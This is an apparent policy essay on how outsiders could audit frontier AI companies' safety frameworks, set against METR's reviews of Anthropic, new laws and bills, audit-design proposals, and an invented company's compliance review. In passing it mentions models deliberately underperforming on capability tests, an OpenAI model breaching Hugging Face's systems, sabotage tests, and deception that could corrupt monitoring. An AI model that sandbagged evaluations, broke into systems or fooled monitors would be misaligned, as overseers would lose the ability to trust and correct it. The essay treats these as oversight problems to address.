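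METR's estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic had reached the policy's threshold. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained period before AI mattered much, while METR compared it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that progress at Anthropic may have been unusually slow in that period, which would make the later increase look larger. The policy also covers overall capabilities, but benchmarks mostly contain tasks with gradable answers. And on a simple reading of METR's figures, if progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to only 1.8 times its earlier level. A company that wanted to say it hadn't reached the threshold could cite several of these points.

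Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on its observations of current models.

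The company's official position changed five days after METR, an outside reviewer, published its finding that a company statement about a safety threshold was misleading. Nothing public shows that METR's findings caused the change, and securities law gives a company its own reasons to be careful about what it tells investors. Still, none of the Global Network Initiative's published verdicts has produced anything as specific.

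METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In October, Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

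### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published two months before the November reports, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had itself disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

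The point about staffing is fair, since two and a half people for eleven weeks comes to about half a year of one person's work, on a question that Anthropic's own researchers couldn't agree on. The ties to Anthropic are also real. One member of the METR team discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. METR disclosed all of this. The Global Network Initiative bars its assessors from seeking a job with a company for a year after assessing it.

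But friendly reviewers would be unlikely to write what METR wrote in May and November. Gyges has a stronger case about METR's lack of authority. METR can't compel Anthropic to hand over a document or give it access again next year, and it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR doesn't take fees from Anthropic, but it has nothing to evaluate without access, so it faces much the same pressure as an auditor who depends on a client's fees.

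Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions to get a report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Unlike METR, Congress could force Anthropic to produce it.

### A smaller promise

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards weren't ready. This was the most important change to its commitments that year, but a reviewer checking for breaches would have missed it, even with full access and independence, because it wasn't a breach.

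Anthropic argued that if it alone stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The argument has some force, because a pause by one company out of five or six might delay dangerous models very little and would take away that company's influence over the rest. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and took credit for it. A pause commitment also barely constrains a company until a model gets close to the threshold, so Anthropic dropped it at about the time it might have started to matter. And if every developer will pause only when the others do, none will pause first.

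In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic trains a model whose safeguards aren't ready. A reviewer checking compliance with the 2023 policy would report a serious breach. Under the current policy, the same reviewer might find that Anthropic had done everything it promised, even though its conduct and the danger were the same. To notice the problem, a reviewer would have to compare the two versions or ask whether the new one is adequate.

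Anthropic's policy now gives outsiders less to hold the company to, but the regular risk reports it publishes give them more to examine. Mowshowitz (2026), who was sceptical of the reports at first, credits the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* with revealing alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. METR could catch the understatement in August only because it had a published report to compare with the private version.

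### What the law requires

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Must an outsider check that a company follows its framework? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code under the AI Act, published in July 2025 | No, but outsiders must test some models |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | No |
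| Great American AI Act | Draft | Provides for licensed verification organisations |
| Anthropic's bill | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised to rewrite part | Provides for evaluators, who would need no licence |

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, and they can follow the Code of Practice to show that they meet those duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company must give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office and do its own assessment, at least once a year, of whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. It must also bring in independent evaluators to test its models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

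The code therefore addresses compliance directly but lets the company assess its own. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it. Its powers to enforce these rules took effect in August 2026. By mid-October the EU had opened its first AI Act inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a headline on the site that published *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* (Linford, 2026). The power to fine companies gives officials leverage that METR lacks, though an inquiry is not a regular review.

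California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe how far they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers. This protection could matter more than the fine, because an employee who knows that managers skipped a test may be a better source than any assessor.

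But a California developer can still change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. So the law would have required Anthropic to explain why it dropped the pause commitment, but would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping it.

New York's RAISE Act follows much the same model after the governor negotiated changes to the original bill. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state requires an independent audit.

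### Bills and proposals

The draft Great American AI Act would go further than the state laws by giving a role to licensed verification organisations. Under licensing, someone other than the AI company would decide who is competent to review it, much as the FSC's accreditation body decides which certification bodies are competent. Licensing alone would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed organisation.

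Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

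Six weeks later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

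In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause, so the delay was voluntary and the company could end it at any time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

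David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge is that large AI companies want rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't. It is worth taking seriously because banks and clothing brands shaped the rules of older schemes to suit themselves. But the charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A company with billions in revenue can easily accommodate six evaluators, whereas a government power to block training would first affect the companies that train the most powerful models, including Anthropic.

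The proposed wait may also be shorter than it sounds. Anthropic published its risk report on August 14, and METR's review explaining what the report had understated came out 83 days later.

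## How should a review of an AI company's safety commitments be designed?

Two detailed proposals describe how outsiders could check an AI company's safety practices. Homewood and colleagues propose a compliance review, which would check only whether the company follows its own framework. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a wider audit that would also assess the company against the law and industry best practice. Homewood and Brundage each worked on both proposals. Some of their co-authors work for METR or Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models and might carry out such reviews.

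### Six questions

Homewood and colleagues divide a compliance review into six questions and offer three answers to each:

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and a firm that evaluates AI models | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| What can they see? | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | Also internal procedures and reports, and staff interviews | Also everyday messages, system logs and the models |
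| What do they check against? | The framework's own wording | A short list of specific checks | A detailed list of specific checks |
| Who learns the result? | The public learns that a review took place | The public gets the overall result; customers and officials get a summary | The public gets a summary; customers and officials get the details |
| What does a breach delay? | Nothing | Certain actions, until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until it complies in more key areas |
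| How often? | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

Outsiders would learn very little from the cheapest kind of review. Reviewers who read organisation charts and board minutes can confirm that a safety committee exists and that it met, but not that engineers waited for its decision. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that such a review may miss breaches, but think it could suit a company's first review if more thorough ones follow. However, the company could then announce that a famous accounting firm had reviewed its safety framework, and most readers would assume the firm had checked much more than it did.

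Even the comprehensive version leaves the company with a lot of control. The company picks the reviewer and decides in advance which areas are important enough to delay a model. It could also choose to act only on the findings it agrees with.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues concentrate on how much confidence an audit can justify. They define four levels, and at each one the auditor sees more and takes less on trust:

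| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents, interviews with key staff | Obvious gaps, and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Anything the company hides, and its other systems |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the insides of key systems, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across teams | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice | Faults outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
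| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small secret runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet |

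A level 1 auditor can say there were no glaring problems. A level 3 auditor's conclusion is very likely true, but someone who expects the company to cheat still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high. A level 4 audit should satisfy even rival governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and, as a near-term goal, level 2 for the most advanced. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 with heavy investment in the technology.

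Level 2 is the lowest audit level that is much use for checking promises. A level 1 auditor largely accepts the company's account, whereas a level 2 auditor compares release checklists and decision records with what staff say happened. During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR held interviews and saw internal data, as a level 2 auditor would, but it was answering a single question and didn't try the unreleased models.

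### Appointing the assessor

The Gujarat trial makes it hard to defend letting a company choose and pay its own assessor. Homewood and colleagues nevertheless leave the choice to the company. They recognise that reviewers want to keep big clients, so they suggest picking a firm that sells the company nothing else. Brundage and colleagues go further. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company, and at level 3 they require the money to come from someone else, though they don't settle who.

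Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would be hard to copy, because few people are qualified to review a frontier model and many of them own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues propose barring the lead auditor from holding shares in the audited company, but letting recent employees do narrow technical jobs under the lead's supervision. They also propose training academics, who have many of the necessary skills and don't sell a product.

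A scheme could appoint an independent lead assessor who hires specialists. The lead needs real authority over them. Otherwise, a specialist who used to work for the company could make the judgement while the lead only signs the report.

A scheme with only a few members would also lose much of its income if one of them left. The loss would do less harm if members paid several years in advance, or if foundations or governments contributed money, but a voluntary scheme can't make a developer renew.

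### What the assessor can see

Companies have good reason to limit what an assessor sees, because a leak could help attackers or rivals. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model ended up on a public file-sharing network. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One.

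*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines these risks for RUSI, a British defence think tank. The paper drew on 39 experts and had financial support from Google, which has an interest in how much outsiders get to see. It distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access reveals everything, including the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

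Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each kind of access increases risks such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous. Querying the model and seeing its test results carry the lowest overall risk, although the risk of leaking those results by accident is high. The ratings are expert judgements rather than counts of incidents, and Hurel and colleagues expect to revise them.

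In a compliance review, an assessor can check whether a company finished its tests on time mostly by reading test logs, approval emails and access records, and by conducting interviews. The assessor seldom needs to copy or alter a model. White-box access wouldn't answer the question, because a model's weights don't show whether a manager waited for the test results.

The company can show these records on its own premises and computers, block copying, log what the assessor opens, and make the assessor's passwords expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues recommend such controls and stress automatic expiry, because forgotten accounts make every other risk worse.

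They also found no agreed meaning of "adequate access". A scheme should therefore list in advance the records its assessors will need, so that a company can't call an awkward request unreasonable halfway through a review.

Companies will sometimes refuse to give assessors information, and only some of these refusals will be justified. The Global Network Initiative requires assessors to report missing information but sets no penalty for withholding it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors already do, and that an arbitrator settle disputes. This seems the best available substitute for a legal power to demand documents, because a company that refused without good reason couldn't get a clean verdict.

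### Keeping up with the models

Homewood and colleagues suggest yearly reviews, even in the comprehensive version of their proposal. That is more often than the Global Network Initiative's assessments, but a yearly review would probably still have missed the few weeks between OpenAI's pause on Astra and its release, when a finding could have affected the decision.

Brundage and colleagues would time reviews according to what the auditor is checking. Once or twice a year may be enough for governance and safety culture. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor for changes that can happen any day, such as a new setting on a safety filter. An audit's conclusion would lapse once the facts behind it changed.

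A reviewer can quickly confirm that the required tests for a new model finished before staff got access, provided the company keeps decent records. Speed matters because companies won't want a review to delay every model. Judging whether the tests were any good takes much longer and can wait for the yearly review, unless the quick check turns up a problem. Homewood and colleagues note that staff may behave better when they expect a review. This is a weakness in a yearly scheme, but if each new model triggers a check, any improvement comes when it is most useful.

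### Choosing what to examine

A frontier AI company trains far fewer major models than an internet company receives government requests, so an assessor could check the basic dates for every model instead of picking eight cases. The assessor would then need samples only for smaller, more frequent decisions, such as exceptions to a security rule. Homewood and colleagues suggest testing a random set of checks. A small random sample easily misses a rare breach, so the assessor should also test some checks that staff or outsiders have reason to worry about.

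Reviewers need a complete list of a company's models to check every one. NGOs can't suggest a model they have never heard of, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may approve a company's best-known system without examining a riskier internal one. FSC certificates leave a similar gap at timber companies.

One remedy is to check how the company used its computing power, much as an investigator could compare a sawmill's purchases with its sales. Suppose a company's chips did 100 million hours of work in three months, and the projects on its list account for 85 million. The company would have to say what the other 15 million were for. Brundage and colleagues consider this technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower levels to take most claims about computing on trust. An easier check is to compare the company's list of models with the system that controls which models its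 staff can use.

### Judging vague promises and uncertain tests

"Good faith effort" is too loose a standard for a promise to finish a test before using a model. Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking each promise into specific yes-or-no checks. For example, a company might promise to keep its safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. The checks could include whether two named employees are responsible for it and whether someone reviews the threats every quarter.

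A company can pass such checks and still have a bad safety case, so the list should include some tests of substance. The assessor or the scheme should also have to approve it before the review starts. Homewood and colleagues would have the company or a firm it hires write the list, but when Facebook's management wrote the criteria for PwC's privacy assessments, the results were poor.

The science of testing AI models is also less settled than the inspection methods in the older schemes. A building inspector can recognize a usable fire exit, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Testers may fail to draw out a model's full abilities, and the model may deliberately underperform. A level 2 auditor would therefore repeat some of the company's tests and look for signs of deliberate underperformance.

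An assessor can usually reach a firm conclusion about whether the company ran the promised test on the right model by the right date. The assessor should judge separately how much the result proves. That question may have no definite answer, in which case the assessor should report "could not determine" instead of forcing a pass or a fail. Companies must not be able to advertise that verdict as a pass.

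The assessor should apply the version of the framework in force at the time. To catch changes like Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, the assessor should also list the changes since the last review in the report and identify those that weakened a safeguard.

### Publishing findings and correcting them

Researchers will need published findings, like the factory reports Anner studied, to find out whether AI assessors overlook particular kinds of fault. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to produce a public summary in a standard format, stating what the auditor examined, the level of assurance and the conclusions. If the company writes the summary, the auditor would confirm that it is fair. An arbitrator, or eventually a standards body, would settle disputes over redactions, which would improve on METR's position at Anthropic.

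The public report can name the commitment, the type of fault, how long it lasted and whether the company has fixed it, while the board and a regulator receive the remaining details. Some findings would help attackers or rivals, but many compliance findings would not. For example, learning that a company finished a test nine days late would not help a competitor build a model.

An AI company has no single group of buyers as powerful as the clothing brands in the Bangladesh Accord. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers, investors and government purchasing rules will provide some of the pressure that such buyers would. They admit that not every developer sells to governments, and that some, such as Safe Superintelligence, may sell almost nothing for now.

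Without such pressure, the best option is a penalty the company accepts in advance. It could agree not to give staff any new model until the assessor confirms that it has corrected any serious breach. The penalty would be ineffective if the company could choose which findings to accept. The company could still leave the agreement, but it would have to do so publicly, just after an assessor had found a breach.

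If staff have already used an untested model, the company must correct the breach and also check what the model did in the meantime, because it may have written flawed code or copied data. In a factory, by contrast, removing a locked gate ends the danger from that gate.

### Who would complain?

Complaints were the Fair Labor Association's best source on union-busting, because the victims knew what had happened to them. A safety framework is meant to prevent disasters that haven't happened yet, so there may be no victims to complain until one does. But there are exceptions, such as Hugging Face, which knew that an OpenAI model had breached its systems. A scheme should let companies in that position report directly to the assessor.

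Otherwise, employees are the best witnesses. Homewood and colleagues list reasons they may keep quiet: fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements, a belief that nothing will change, and a financial interest in seeing the model released. They recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers. The company should also tell staff in writing that their confidentiality agreements don't stop them from talking to the assessor. Staff need a way to reach the assessor all year round without going through the company, since a tester who is under pressure in March may have left before a review in November.

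The assessor should use anonymous tips to decide where to look, then try to confirm them from records, so that the report doesn't have to rely on the informant. An employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, and in a small team even a vague tip can reveal who sent it.

### When the government wants secrecy

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They said that there was no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries.

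Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, had asked both companies to pause this research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. The joint statement does not mention such a request or announce a pause.

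*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, that it was unclear whether every company had agreed, and that the discussions had been going on in secret since the summer. VandeHei wrote that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, making the arrangement "like a secret regulatory regime". On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency denies slowing AI.

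The companies may have been right to withhold the details, since attackers could use them, but an assessor would need some of them. Suppose a framework requires stronger security as soon as a model shows a certain level of skill at breaking codes. To check whether the company kept that promise, the assessor has to know when it discovered the skill and when the stronger security began. The companies are withholding the exact timing.

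Secret government requests could also mislead an assessor who doesn't know about them. A company might get credit for following its framework when it paused only because officials asked it to, or be blamed for a late report that officials had told it to delay.

The Global Network Initiative faced a similar problem with Yahoo, which secrecy law probably prevented from telling its assessor about a surveillance order. No public evidence shows that Anthropic and OpenAI are under a comparable legal ban, so they may have more freedom to negotiate. An assessor with a security clearance could examine the dates in secret and report only whether the safeguards were in place in time. Brundage and colleagues discuss clearances only for level 4 audits, but companies evidently need them sooner.

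If the government refuses even that, the verdict should state what it leaves out, for example "this review did not cover the company's work on cryptography". When the topic itself is secret, the report could include a general warning that government restrictions may have hidden relevant facts. Such a warning is honest but not very helpful, because every company's report would probably include the same one.

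An assessor can also check how the company handles secret requests in general, including who may approve an exception to the framework on security grounds and whether that person must record the exception and tell the board. The company can answer these questions without revealing anything classified, and similar questions might have exposed the weakness at Yahoo.

Reporting privately to a regulator doesn't solve the problem when the regulator's own government wants the secrecy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments could appoint board members to the body that supervises auditors, which might make it harder for one government to control. But the United States is unlikely to share code-breaking secrets with such a body.

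### A hypothetical review from start to finish

Larkfield, an invented frontier AI company, promises in version 2.1 of its framework that staff outside the testing team won't use a new model until the company has completed three tests and switched on two safeguards. The tests cover hacking, biological weapons and sabotage (whether the model would secretly undermine the company's work). One safeguard monitors the model's actions, and the other stops it from changing security settings without human approval.

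Larkfield belongs to a scheme that appoints the assessor and pays the assessor from a shared fund. Before the review, the assessor turns Larkfield's promise into specific checks. Each test must have finished before any staff member got access, and the testers must have used the same version of the model that staff received.

In April 2027, the assessor reviews the first three months of the year. Larkfield provides a list of nine models that it has released or plans to release, but the system that controls staff access shows twelve. One of the three missing from the list is M7, a coding model that Larkfield built only for its own engineers.

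The assessor checks the dates for all twelve models and finds a problem with M7:

| Date in 2027 | What happened | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | The hacking test finished | Test log |
| 26 February | The biological weapons test finished | Test log |
| 1 March | Both safeguards were running | Settings log |
| 2 March | A manager signed a memo saying all the tests were complete | Approval memo |
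| 3 March | 400 engineers got access | Access log |
| 12 March | The sabotage test finished | Test log |

The assessor then examines four models in detail: M7, two drawn at random, and one that an employee has raised concerns about. For M7, the assessor interviews two testers, the engineer who opened access, and the manager who signed the memo. The assessor chooses whom to interview and sees them one at a time, without their bosses present.

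The testers say that they had to wait for computers. The manager knew that an earlier version of M7 had passed the sabotage test and treated that as good enough. The engineer says that the system opens access as soon as a manager signs the memo, whether or not the tests have finished.

Larkfield disputes the breach, arguing that the two versions were almost identical and that M7 eventually passed the sabotage test. The assessor includes this argument in the report but rejects it, because the framework requires a test of each new model and Larkfield couldn't have known the result on 3 March. The monitoring records for the nine days contain no sign of sabotage, though the monitor might have missed some.

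The assessor sends the finding to Larkfield's board at once and publishes this statement in May:

> Larkfield broke version 2.1 of its safety framework in March 2027. About 400 staff used an internal model for nine days before the company had finished one of three required tests. Both safeguards were running. The assessor found no sign of harm in the monitoring records, which may not reveal every problem. Larkfield disputes that this was a breach because an earlier version of the model had passed the test. The assessor checked the test dates of twelve models and found no other late tests. Larkfield has until 30 June to change its access system.

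Larkfield changes the system so that nobody gets access to a model until the logs show three finished tests. In June the assessor sets up a dummy model with one test missing and tries to open it to staff, but the system blocks the attempt. The assessor also checks the next two real models. If Larkfield had missed the deadline, it would have had to stop giving new models to staff, as it agreed when it joined the scheme.

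The review establishes that Larkfield ran the sabotage test late, but not that the test would catch a model capable enough to hide its intentions. A level 2 auditor also couldn't rule out that Larkfield had forged the logs or run a thirteenth model on a separate system.

### How the same breach could vanish

Suppose instead that Larkfield hires an accounting firm and negotiates the terms itself. Larkfield limits the review to released models, so the firm never learns about M7.

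Even if the review covers internal models, the firm may miss the breach. Larkfield offers three models as examples and leaves out M7. Picking three of the twelve at random would have given the firm only a one in four chance of including M7. Even if M7 is included, the firm reads the memo of 2 March, which says that all the tests were complete. The firm could learn from the test logs that this is false, but Larkfield has withheld them on security grounds, and the firm accepts this because its contract allows it.

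A tester might still mention the late test in an interview. But the firm is judging whether Larkfield made a good faith effort over the whole period, and one late test out of 36 doesn't change its conclusion. It puts the matter in a confidential list of suggestions, and nobody checks whether the access system changes.

In April, Larkfield also rewrites its framework to let staff use a model for up to 14 days before the tests are finished. The independent firm reviewing Larkfield uses the current version, under which M7's nine days would not be a breach. Larkfield then announces that an independent firm has reviewed its safety framework and found no breaches.
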